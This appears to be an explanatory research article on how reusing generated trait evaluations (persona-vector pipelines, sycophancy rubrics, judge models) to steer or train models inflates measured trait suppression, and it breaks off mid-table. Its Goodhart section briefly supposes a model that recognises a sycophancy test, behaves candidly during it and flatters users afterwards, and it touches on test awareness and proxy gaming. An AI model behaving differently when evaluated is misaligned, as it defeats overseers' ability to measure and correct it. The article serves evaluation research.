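# Reusing generated trait evaluations as training or steering targets: how the measurements lose validity

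## How trait evaluations are generated and reused

A trait evaluation tests how a language model tends to behave, rather than what it knows or can do. Traits are dispositions that show across many situations, such as malice, rudeness, making facts up and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To test for a trait, a researcher needs questions or scenarios that give it a chance to appear (items), written instructions for scoring the answers (a rubric) and a scorer, now usually a second language model (the judge). Together, the items, rubric and judge form the instrument. The trait score is the average score the judge gives a model's answers, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

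Language models now write much of the material in trait evaluations, which makes the evaluations easy to produce in bulk. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) generated contrasting instructions for 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic". Researchers also use such materials to suppress the measured trait in the model. Reuse here means using the same materials both to change a model and to measure the change. It can make the trait appear to fall further than it has.

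### Origins

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write many behavioural test questions, including sets on sycophancy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used questions from that collection to change a model's behaviour in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each question had two answer choices, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. The team ran Llama 2 on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally at each layer) at the letter's position. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over many such pairs to get a direction inside the model. Adding that direction to the activations while the model wrote made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

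Only some of these items were model-written. The sycophancy data came from two of the 2022 sets, most of the other behaviours used human-written questions from the same collection, and GPT-4 wrote new questions for hallucination and refusal. The team held out 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour for testing. For sycophancy, they also wrote open-ended questions by hand to cover a broader range of sycophantic answers than multiple choice allowed. The later automated pipeline has no built-in step for writing such questions by hand.

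Runjin Chen and colleagues published that pipeline in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". Later teams have copied it closely, and some have used it unchanged.

### From a description to a score

The pipeline starts from a short description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines sycophancy as "telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true". A capable language model then uses the description to write everything else. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes five pairs of contrasting instructions, forty questions and a rubric. The researchers use twenty of the questions to extract a steering vector and the other twenty to evaluate it.

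One instruction in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For sycophancy, *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses an instruction that tells the model to agree with users "even if you have to compromise factual accuracy", and it lists "candid" as the opposite trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so they put the same contrast into a character sketch. In one version, a man named Alex drops every opinion as soon as he senses disagreement, while in the other he changes his mind only when persuaded. The model then continues a scenario, such as one in which a friend asks Alex whether a business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes.

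Pairing each of twenty questions with five sycophantic instructions and five opposite ones gives a hundred answers that should show sycophancy and a hundred that should not. Models do not always comply, so a judge model is given the trait, the question and the answer, and either scores the answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present) or marks it as a refusal. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, kept an answer to a sycophantic instruction only if it scored above 50, and an answer to the opposite instruction only if it scored below 50. Claude Haiku had written their prompts, so they used another company's model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge to reduce the risk of bias. Wu and Henriksson, like Moskvoretskii and colleagues, also had the judge score each answer for coherence and dropped the garbled ones.

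For the measurement, the model answers the other twenty questions without any instruction to be sycophantic, commonly ten times each. The judge scores all 200 answers, and the mean of these scores is the trait score.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, generated 50 moral dilemmas to extract a vector for altruism and crossed them with five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, for 500 combinations. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) automated more of the first step by giving Claude Sonnet 4 only the name of a trait and having it write the description too. The model then returned the five instruction pairs and the rubric in one reply.

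### From answers to a steering vector

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it holds one long list of numbers per token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own output. To get a steering vector, researchers average these lists over the tokens of each answer that passed the filter, then over all the sycophantic answers and all the non-sycophantic ones separately, and subtract. Wu and Henriksson use exactly this difference of two means. In slightly simpler symbols, for trait $t$ at layer $l$:

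$$\mathbf{v}_{t,l} = \mathbf{m}^{+} - \mathbf{m}^{-}, \qquad \mathbf{m}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{N_{\pm}} \sum_{k=1}^{N_{\pm}} \mathbf{h}^{\pm}_{l,k}$$

Here $N_{+}$ is the number of retained answers that show the trait, $N_{-}$ the number that show its opposite, $\mathbf{h}^{\pm}_{l,k}$ the averaged activation for the $k$-th answer in either set, and $\mathbf{m}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{m}^{-}$ the means of the two sets. Anything the sets share, such as the topics of the questions, should cancel out. In the multiple-choice version of 2023, the two prompts differed by one letter, so little besides the behaviour could remain after the subtraction. Free-text answers differ in many ways at once. If sycophantic answers are also longer or warmer in tone, the vector will partly reflect length or warmth too.

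Steering means adding the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

$$\mathbf{h}_l \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_l + \alpha\, \mathbf{v}_{t,l}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards sycophancy and a negative value pushes it away. Because activation sizes differs between models and layers, Moskvoretskii and colleagues first scale the vector to the typical activation size at that layer, so that a given coefficient has roughly the same strength in each case. A coefficient that is too large in either direction makes the text incoherent, which is one reason teams report a coherence score next to the trait score.

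### Preventative steering

Subtracting the vector at generation time has a drawback, because it disturbs the model's activations throughout everything it writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on data that contains many sycophantic answers. Training adjusts the weights until such answers become likely. If the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the activations during training, the vector already pushes the model towards sycophancy, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer then removes the vector, which should leave a less sycophantic model than fine-tuning without it would.

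Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, give a practical reason to prefer preventative steering to subtracting the vector at generation time. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a thousand recent facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Both methods brought the hallucination score back to its starting level, but the model still answered 79% of questions on the new facts correctly after preventative steering, compared with 37% when the vector was subtracted. They steered at all layers. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied preventative steering to sycophancy and hallucination in three models, at one layer per model and trait. They tried coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, where 0 is ordinary fine-tuning and can serve as a baseline.

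The opposite experiment gives some support to the idea that the method works because the vector does what the weights would otherwise learn to do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a run in which another team steered a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. The run used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single training seed per condition, so the result is only suggestive.

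Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering but uses a prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on data that included a system prompt telling the model it was malicious. When tested without that prompt, the model showed much less broad misalignment than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Preventative steering remains mostly a research method, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) leaves it out of its experiments partly because developers do not commonly use it in production training.

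### Three later uses of the same materials

Once the questions, rubric, judge and vector exist, researchers can use them in at least three ways to change a model:

- **Choosing directions.** A team computes vectors at many layers, tries them at several strengths, and keeps the combination that moves the trait score most on the evaluation questions.
- **Filtering data.** A team scores training examples for the trait, with the judge or by measuring how far their activations lie along the vector, and removes the high scorers before training.
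- **Rewarding training.** A team turns the rubric score, or a measurement along the vector, into part of the reward that the model learns to increase.

So far, the second use is better documented for inspecting data than for filtering it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the datasets from every training stage onto a sycophancy vector to find which ones activate it most strongly. The vector is built from an established sycophancy test, not from newly generated items. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screens training corpora against eight persona directions, including sycophancy, and notes that the method cannot warn of problems outside those eight. *Anatomy of Post-Training* is the direct example of the third use. It uses trait vectors for styles such as "playful" and "poetic" to shape the reward.

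### What the two sets of questions share

Using separate questions for extraction and evaluation prevents a vector from scoring well merely because it fits the twenty extraction questions. However, the rest of the measurement instrument is the same for both sets.

| Part | When building the vector | When measuring the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Trait description | Source of the instructions, questions and rubric | The same description |
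| Instruction pairs | Five pairs | None |
| Questions | 20 | 20 others, from the same generator |
| Rubric | Sorts answers at a score of 50 | The same rubric, averaged from 0 to 100 |
| Judge | Usually GPT-4.1-mini | Usually the same model |

Suppose the rubric gives friendly answers a slightly higher sycophancy score than they deserve. Friendly answers are then more likely to pass the filter for sycophantic examples, and the vector partly encodes friendliness. Subtracting the vector makes the model colder. The judge uses the same rubric, so it scores the colder answers as less sycophantic on both old and new questions. Part of the drop in the score is therefore a drop in friendliness, and testing on twenty new questions cannot reveal this because the error is in the rubric.

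Published work routinely follows this arrangement. Tang and colleagues used the unmodified pipeline to extract their vectors and its scoring half to measure trait expression. They added three outside benchmarks, but those test compliance with harmful or unsafe requests, so the study contains no second measurement of sycophancy. Chen and Arditi likewise scored hallucination with the original pipeline's method, using 20 evaluation questions and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

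Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge model for the filter has little effect on the vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rebuilt their vectors with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini and compared the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at least 0.93 for all four of their traits, including sycophancy. This is perhaps because the instructions are so blunt that many answers fall clearly on one side of 50, and any competent judge would sort those the same way. The prompts and thresholds stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show how much they matter.

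The wording and format of the items made far more difference. For the trait "evil", the same team extracted vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and every pair of vectors had a similarity below 0.5. All three still steered the model towards malice. Evidently, several directions can count as the same trait, and the choice of prompts determines which one a team gets.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled the answers used to build their sycophancy vector for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting a false or doubtful premise. Validation of feelings was rare throughout training, which they attribute partly to the extraction prompts. Evaluation questions written from the same description may well have the same gap, in which case a model's sycophancy score could fall to zero while it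 continued to validate users' feelings.

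## What reuse means and how to measure the inflation it causes

Reuse comes in degrees, because a team rarely reuses an entire instrument. The clearest way to describe a case is to list which of the instrument's six important parts the team used both to change the model and to measure the change.

| Shared part | What the intervention may fit instead of the trait | Change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
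| Items | Wording and topics of particular questions | New questions from the same generator |
| Generating model and prompt | The kinds of situation this generator tends to invent | Questions from another model, or from people |
| Trait description | Only those sides of the trait that the description mentions | A description written independently |
| Rubric | Features that the rubric confuses with the trait | A rubric written without sight of the old one |
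| Judge | The scoring habits of one model | Another judge model, or human raters |
| Conversational format | Behaviour in short, single questions | Longer conversations, emails, tasks with tools |

A fully independent instrument shares none of these parts, but it must still measure the same trait. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents that learn from experience, notes that a better score may only reflect a reused template if the practice tasks demonstrate the test procedure. It also notes that when practice and test have nothing in common, a flat score doesn't show whether the agent learned. Similarly, if a vector lowers sycophancy but leaves rudeness unchanged, the rudeness result is not evidence that the vector failed to lower sycophancy.

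### How reuse differs from leakage and from training on the test task

Leakage means that the text of a test ends up in a model's training data, and developers look for it by comparing texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check covered instructions and problem statements but not reference answers or private scoring criteria. That is reasonable when the worry is leakage, but the same check would not flag a steering vector that a team built on one set of questions and tested on an entirely different set, using the same rubric for both.

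*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, distinguishes three routes by which information about a test can reach a model. Samples from the same source can end up in both the training and test data. Test samples can be near-copies of training samples, which a search for matching text will miss. Someone can also query the same held-out set repeatedly, which passes information through the evaluator without any test text entering the training data. Reusing a trait evaluation mostly leaks information by this third route, but near-copies are also a risk because the same generator writes both sets of questions.

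Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Their examples include adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data, and they consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

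They also produced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on task data and leaving the originals unchanged. The copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the difference.

Their experiment on format is the most relevant to trait evaluations. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is usually the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The content of the questions had not changed, so memorised test text is an unlikely explanation. Familiarity with a format can evidently change a score by ten points or more. However, these benchmarks test ability, and the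 gaps are between different models, so we can infer little from the results about how large the effect would be for a trait.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before the test. Fine-tuning every model on arithmetic problems before an arithmetic test is fair, but this remedy does not work for traits, because fine-tuning a model on sycophancy questions would change how sycophantic it is. Their method of changing only the format and looking at the difference also works for traits.

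### Three borderline cases

A team that asks the same generator, with the same prompt, for fifty new questions is still reusing everything except the wording. If the generator keeps producing questions in which a user announces a business plan and hopes for praise, a model that has learned to criticise business plans will do well on any number of them, but it may still agree with a user who gets a historical date wrong.

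Replacing the judge but keeping the old rubric removes only part of the problem. The new judge will not share the old one's habits, such as giving higher marks to bulleted answers, but it will repeat any error in the rubric, such as a penalty for friendliness. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the concern, which they call "evaluation circularity", and they checked their judge against human experts and against judges from other organisations. These checks test the scorer but cannot establish whether the generated questions cover the trait.

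In a more distant test, the same team had GPT-4o turn an established personality questionnaire into scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini, the judge from their main pipeline, scored the answers on a five-point scale. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and questionnaire score was above 0.9, so the vectors affect more than the answers to the generated questions. But a correlation can't measure inflation, because it would be just as high if every change on the questionnaire were half as large as the change on the generated questions.

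The last case is a researcher who never trains on an item but compares the trait scores of ten methods and publishes the best one. This is also reuse, because the items influenced which method the researcher reported. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly count choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark results as implicit training on the test task. The bias from picking the best of several results can be large. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for emotional support conversations and tried adding more dimensions to it. The gains on the data used for selection overstated the benefit on other data about eightfold. Looking at a score once is not reuse if the researcher would have reported it whatever it was.

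### From a trait score to inflation

Let instrument $I$ have $n$ items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let a model $m$ answer each of them $K$ times. Write $y_{ik}$ for the $k$-th answer to item $i$, and $J_I(x_i, y_{ik})$ for the judge's score of that answer. The trait score is then:

$$S_I(m) = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_I(x_i, y_{ik})$$

Now let $m_0$ be an untreated control model and $m_1$ the model after the intervention. The fall in the trait score on instrument $I$ is

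$$\Delta_I = S_I(m_0) - S_I(m_1)$$

When $I$ is the reused instrument $R$, this fall is the apparent suppression. Inflation is the part of it that an independent instrument $V$ does not confirm:

$$\text{inflation} = \Delta_R - \Delta_V$$

A hypothetical example shows how to break the inflation into parts. A team suppresses sycophancy in a model, then measures the result four times, with each evaluation less like the original than the last.

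| Instrument | Untreated model | Treated model | Fall | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused items, old rubric and judge | 72 | 20 | 52 | – |
| Fresh items from the same generator, old rubric and judge | 70 | 24 | 46 | 6 |
| Items from another generator in another format, old rubric and judge | 64 | 36 | 28 | 18 |
| Items from the other generator, new rubric and judge | 60 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

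The apparent suppression is 52 points and the independent instrument measures 20, so the inflation is 32 points, the sum of 6, 18 and 8. The intervention did reduce sycophancy, but by a little under two fifths of the reported amount. If the team had stopped after testing fresh questions from the same generator, they would have found only 6 of the 32 points and concluded that the result held up well.

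The 18-point loss could come from the new generator, the new format, or both, because the team changed them together. To separate the two effects, the team would need items from the new generator in the old format. The 8-point loss likewise combines the effects of changing the rubric and changing the judge.

How the inflation divides between the items and the scoring depends on which the team replaces first. Suppose the team first applies the new rubric and judge to the answers on the reused items, and finds a fall of 38 points. The scoring then accounts for 14 points of inflation (52 minus 38) and the items for 18 (38 minus 20). The total is still 32, but the scoring accounted for only 8 points when the items were replaced first. This difference can arise if the reused questions often produce gushing answers, which the old rubric scores inaccurately, while the other generator's questions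 rarely do. Neither split is the correct one, so a team can score all three sets of answers under both the old and the new scoring and report the range. This requires only some extra judging, because the answers already exist.

Huang and colleagues kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the rubric. With the original rubric, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for restraint, meaning knowing when not to give advice. With an enlarged rubric of eleven dimensions, the gap was 2.53 points. Their procedure adds or drops dimensions but never rewords one, so the judge used the same definition of restraint both times. The two results agree, but the comparison could not have exposed a mistake in that definition.

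Subtracting one fall from another makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. One judge may keep its scores near the middle of the range, which makes every fall look smaller. One way to check is to score the same reference answers on both scales. Suppose the old rubric and judge give blatantly sycophantic answers 90 and blunt answers 10, while the new ones give them 65 and 15. The difference is 80 points on the old scale and 50 on the new one. If the relation is roughly linear, the confirmed fall of 20 points equals 32 points on the old scale, and the inflation is 20 points instead of 32.

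Running one judge repeatedly will not reveal this problem. Huang and colleagues found that the variation between judges was about 15 times the variation between two runs of the same judge. Rewriting the rubric around things a judge can count reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85% but barely helped a weak one. Countable criteria may therefore make scales easier to compare, although judges can agree perfectly while counting the wrong thing.

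**Random error.** Small losses may be noise. If the fall varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 4.5 for the average over twenty questions and about 6.3 for the difference between two separate sets of twenty. The 6-point loss on fresh items would then be indistinguishable from zero, though the total of 32 would still be too large to be noise. If the variation comes from the questions themselves, collecting more answers to the same questions would not reduce these errors.

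Measuring inflation requires a control: the untreated model must also be scored on both the reused and the independent instruments. In the example, the untreated model scores 72 on the reused instrument and 60 on the independent one, while the treated model scores 20 and 40. Treatment therefore lowers the score by 52 points on the reused instrument but by only 20 on the independent one, an inflation of 32. Comparing only the treated model's scores would put the inflation at 20. Without the untreated scores, the treated model's higher score on the independent instrument could mean that the suppression failed or that the instrument gives every model higher scores.

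When the intervention involves fine-tuning, the better control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the step meant to suppress the trait, as in Tang and colleagues' baseline runs. The starting model is often the wrong control because the fine-tuning data alone can shift the trait.

The estimate also depends on the quality of the independent instrument. If its questions rarely give sycophancy a chance to appear, the treated and untreated models will both score near zero, and nearly all of the suppression will look like inflation. A low score for the untreated model is a warning sign of this problem.

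### Four ways a proxy can fail

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together. In each, optimising a proxy breaks its statistical link to the goal. For trait suppression, the goal is a model with less of the trait and the proxy is a lower trait score.

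Regressional Goodhart requires only imperfect measurement. If the measured fall is the true fall plus random error, choosing the largest measured fall also selects for favourable error. When a steering vector scores best of many, part of its lead comes from the particular answers the model happened to give. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician can correct for the expected error. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy, so pushing the proxy higher does harm. Trait scores range from 0 to 100, which limits the size of any single error, but a reward measured along a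 steering vector has no such limit.

Optimisation can also push a model into a region where nobody has checked the measure, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to using a wind gauge in a storm stronger than it was designed for. Suppose a team subtracts a sycophancy vector so strongly that the model contradicts everything a user says, including true statements. The judge finds no flattery and gives a score near zero. The rubric worked on ordinary answers because those that disagreed with the user were usually candid. A coherence score would not catch the failure, since the answers still read well.

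In causal Goodhart, the intervention changes something that accompanies the goal without causing it. Sycophantic answers often open with praise for the question. A team that filters such openings out of the training data may get a model that drops the compliment but still endorses the user's false claim. If the judge treats the compliment as evidence of sycophancy, the score falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. If longer answers tend to be better only because they contain more information, training towards a high predicted rating may make answers longer without making them more informative. The same paper predicts that causal and regressional effects will look alike in its experiments. A curve of scores may therefore not show which effect is present, but a second rubric that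 ignores opening praise could.

The remaining variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. A model might recognise a sycophancy test, answer candidly during it, and flatter users afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might break down once models were capable of them. By 2026 evaluators were measuring it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage research, treats awareness of being tested as a reason that test results may not predict behaviour in deployment. It separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the task causes the suspicion and real users bring the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious in deployment and the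 test remains informative. Generated trait questions may not meet this condition, since few users ask a chatbot twenty unconnected moral questions in a row. All four instruments in the worked example could miss this failure if a model can recognise them all as tests.

Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives in the adversarial variant. They cite the story, possibly a legend, that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed the snakes. Training a model with a rubric score as its reward is similar, because the developer uses the measure itself to shape the model's behaviour, and the model doesn't need to have a hidden goal beforehand.

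### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers have studied the same problem for decades. When schools face consequences for their test results, scores can rise more than students' knowledge does, and researchers call the excess "score inflation". Jacob and Levitt write that much of the observed gain under high-stakes testing in the United States did not carry over to other standardised tests. Researchers dispute the cause. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames lax test security rather than high stakes. The dispute matters less for generated trait evaluations, because a team that reuses its own evaluation has complete access to it and usually wants the score to change.

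*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes a test as a collection of performance elements, which are all the things that affect either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes, and an inference weight, which is how much the element matters to the conclusion. Preparation inflates scores when it improves performance on elements that count for more in the score than in the conclusion.

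The idea carries over to traits with a little arithmetic. Let $\lambda_j$ be the test weight of element $j$, $w_j$ its inference weight, and $d_j$ the fall in that element after an intervention. If the score is a weighted sum, then

$$\text{inflation} = \sum_j (\lambda_j - w_j)\, d_j$$

Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled three kinds of sycophancy: validating feelings, avoiding criticism and accepting false premises. In this invented example, each should count for a third of the trait score, but the instrument gives them weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. It gives the remaining 0.2 to opening praise, which should not count at all. An intervention lowers avoidance of criticism by 30 points, acceptance of false premises by 45 and opening praise by 80, and leaves validation of feelings unchanged. The trait score falls by 46 points, but with the correct weights it would fall by only 25. Of the 21 points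 of inflation, 16 come from counting opening praise and 5 from leaving out validation of feelings.

Koretz and Béguin call the two mechanisms coaching and reallocation. Coaching exploits details of the test that do not matter, as the opening praise does in the example. One test-preparation book for Massachusetts advised students to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers. Reallocation moves teaching time from untested topics to tested ones. Students do improve at what the test covers, but the score no longer represents the whole subject. Rubrics cause both problems, and Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher who said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

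In practice nobody knows the inference weights exactly, so researchers usually look for inflation by comparing the trend in scores on the high-stakes test with the trend on a separate, lower-stakes audit test. Koretz and Béguin note that suitable audit tests are scarce and seldom use the same scale, and that students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. They propose placing audit items inside the main test instead. Content audit items cover material that the regular questions leave out, while style audit items present the usual material in an unfamiliar form. For sycophancy, a content audit item might present a user who wants sympathy for a plainly unfair grievance. A style audit item might ask the model to write an email to an investor about a business plan from the original questions.

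Koretz and Béguin cite a study of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Examinees generally found close variants of a question, which shared its content and style, easier than questions that shared only its mathematics. Fresh items from the same generator resemble the close variants, which is one reason to expect them to understate inflation.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of the idea, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had documented inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many of the trials, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that audit items would detect inflation of unknown size in a new setting.

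Audit items in school tests have drawbacks whether they are included from the first year or added later. Items included from the first year share a scale with the rest of the test, but their designers must guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may come to recognise the audit items too. Items added later can target patterns that have already appeared in test-preparation books. But by then coaching may have made the regular questions easier, including the ones that link one year's scale to the next, so those questions can't reliably place the new items on the scale. As a fallback, Koretz and Béguin suggest comparing differences, such as whether the gap between regular and audit items is wider in some groups of schools than in others.

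A developer who has kept the untreated model can test it on new questions at any time, which a school cannot do with its students as they were before a high-stakes test. After the intervention, a team can check the old questions and rubric for patterns the model may have exploited, write audit items aimed at those patterns, and score the treated and untreated models on them.

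## Choosing steering directions, layers and strengths

Steering can fit a test even though subtracting a vector while a model writes doesn't change the model's weights. A team still has to choose which answers to build the vector from, which direction to use, which layer to steer and how strongly, and the evaluation can influence all four choices. Its judge filters the answers, its generated instructions shape the direction, and teams often use its trait score to choose the layer and strength.

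### Which answers go into the vector

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the persona-vector pipeline to build vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone, rhyme and emojis, in two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers at the usual threshold of 50, and the same judge later scored the steered models.

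We can roughly estimate how much of the judge's error this filter adds to the vector. Suppose a score is the true level of the trait plus an independent error caused by some irrelevant feature, and both are normally distributed. Removing the answers on the wrong side of 50 then shifts the average trait level and the average error in proportion to their variances. If the trait has a standard deviation of 20 points and the error one of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, so the filter adds one point of error for every four points of trait. When nearly every answer passes, the filter barely changes either average, which fits the close agreement between judges that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found.

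The pipeline can also fail because the model does not produce the answers the pipeline needs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard protocol could not extract some trait directions, but transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered them. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the trait.

The token position where activations are read also affects how well a steering vector works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and tokens used to compute the vector. They tested three models on 20 targets, including flattery, refusal and mentions of cats. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 43% for vectors averaged over the prompt and its answer and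 20% for vectors averaged over the answer alone. They conclude that a vector works best when it is taken just before the model produces the behaviour. Reading the activations before the model answers would also keep the judge out of this step, because there would be no answers to filter.

### Which direction

The instruction pairs probably affect the direction more than the questions do. The best measurements come from work on a different concept, a model's awareness of being tested. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of presenting ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second to make 36 framings. The task text was identical in all of them. Each framing produced one direction, computed with the same difference of means that produces persona vectors.

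Two directions built from the same framing on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged only 0.3749. A single task recovered a framing's direction almost exactly. On another group's material, where the items varied in wording and layout, the direction from a single item had a similarity of only 0.138 to the full direction, so the near-perfect agreement on the first set of tasks partly reflects how uniform they were.

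The persona-vector pipeline uses five instruction pairs, which should help. If those pairs differed as much as Noël's framings did, two vectors averaged over separate sets of five would have a similarity of

$$\frac{5 \times 0.375}{1 + 4 \times 0.375} = 0.75$$

In practice, one generator writes all five pairs from one description, so the pairs are probably more alike than that. Averaging them therefore removes less of what is specific to the generator's wording, and a second generator could produce a vector further from the first than we would expect from the 0.75 figure.

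More questions would not fix this. Noël estimated how reliably the method ranks four Qwen models by test awareness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimated reliability was 0.021 with one framing and unlimited questions, and 0.541 with unlimited framings and the original number of questions. Tests on two other model families supported the pattern but gave quite different values. Noël showed that the direction is unstable but never steered a model, so the study did not measure how this instability affects trait scores.

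A steering direction can also come from a source unrelated to the trait evaluation. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge (the courtroom role, not a model that scores answers). The vectors came from the library that accompanies *The Assistant Axis* and were extracted without sycophancy labels. For comparison, the team built a vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

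They tested both kinds of vector on philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model must choose between two answers. They measured the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. On average, the three role vectors reduced this difference by 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and by 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. All the role vectors had a similarity below 0.17 with the purpose-built one. A vector extracted without a sycophancy rubric can't have picked up that rubric's errors, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the trait evaluation out of the extraction step.

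Kelkar and colleagues still had to choose which roles to report. They left Scientist and Contrarian out of the average because steering towards these roles reduced sycophancy on Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it on Qwen. Including them would lower the Gemma figure from 68% to about 59%. The team reports the omitted results in full and acknowledges that doing so does not remove the selection effect.

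### Why the best of several settings looks too good

Suppose a team tries $k$ settings, where a setting is a combination of direction, layer and strength. Setting $j$ truly lowers the trait score by $\mu_j$, but the team measures a fall of $M_j = \mu_j + \varepsilon_j$. The error $\varepsilon_j$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so each measurement on its own is unbiased. The setting with the largest measured fall, however, probably also had a favourable error. If all the settings are equally good, picking the largest fall amounts to picking the largest error. With independent normal errors, the expected bias is

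$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \varepsilon_j\right] = c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that all the other errors are smaller than $x$, and the factor $k$ appears because any of the settings could have the largest error. The table gives the bias for a standard error of 4 points, which is close to the standard error with twenty questions.

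| Settings tried | $c_k$ | Bias, independent errors | Bias, three quarters of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
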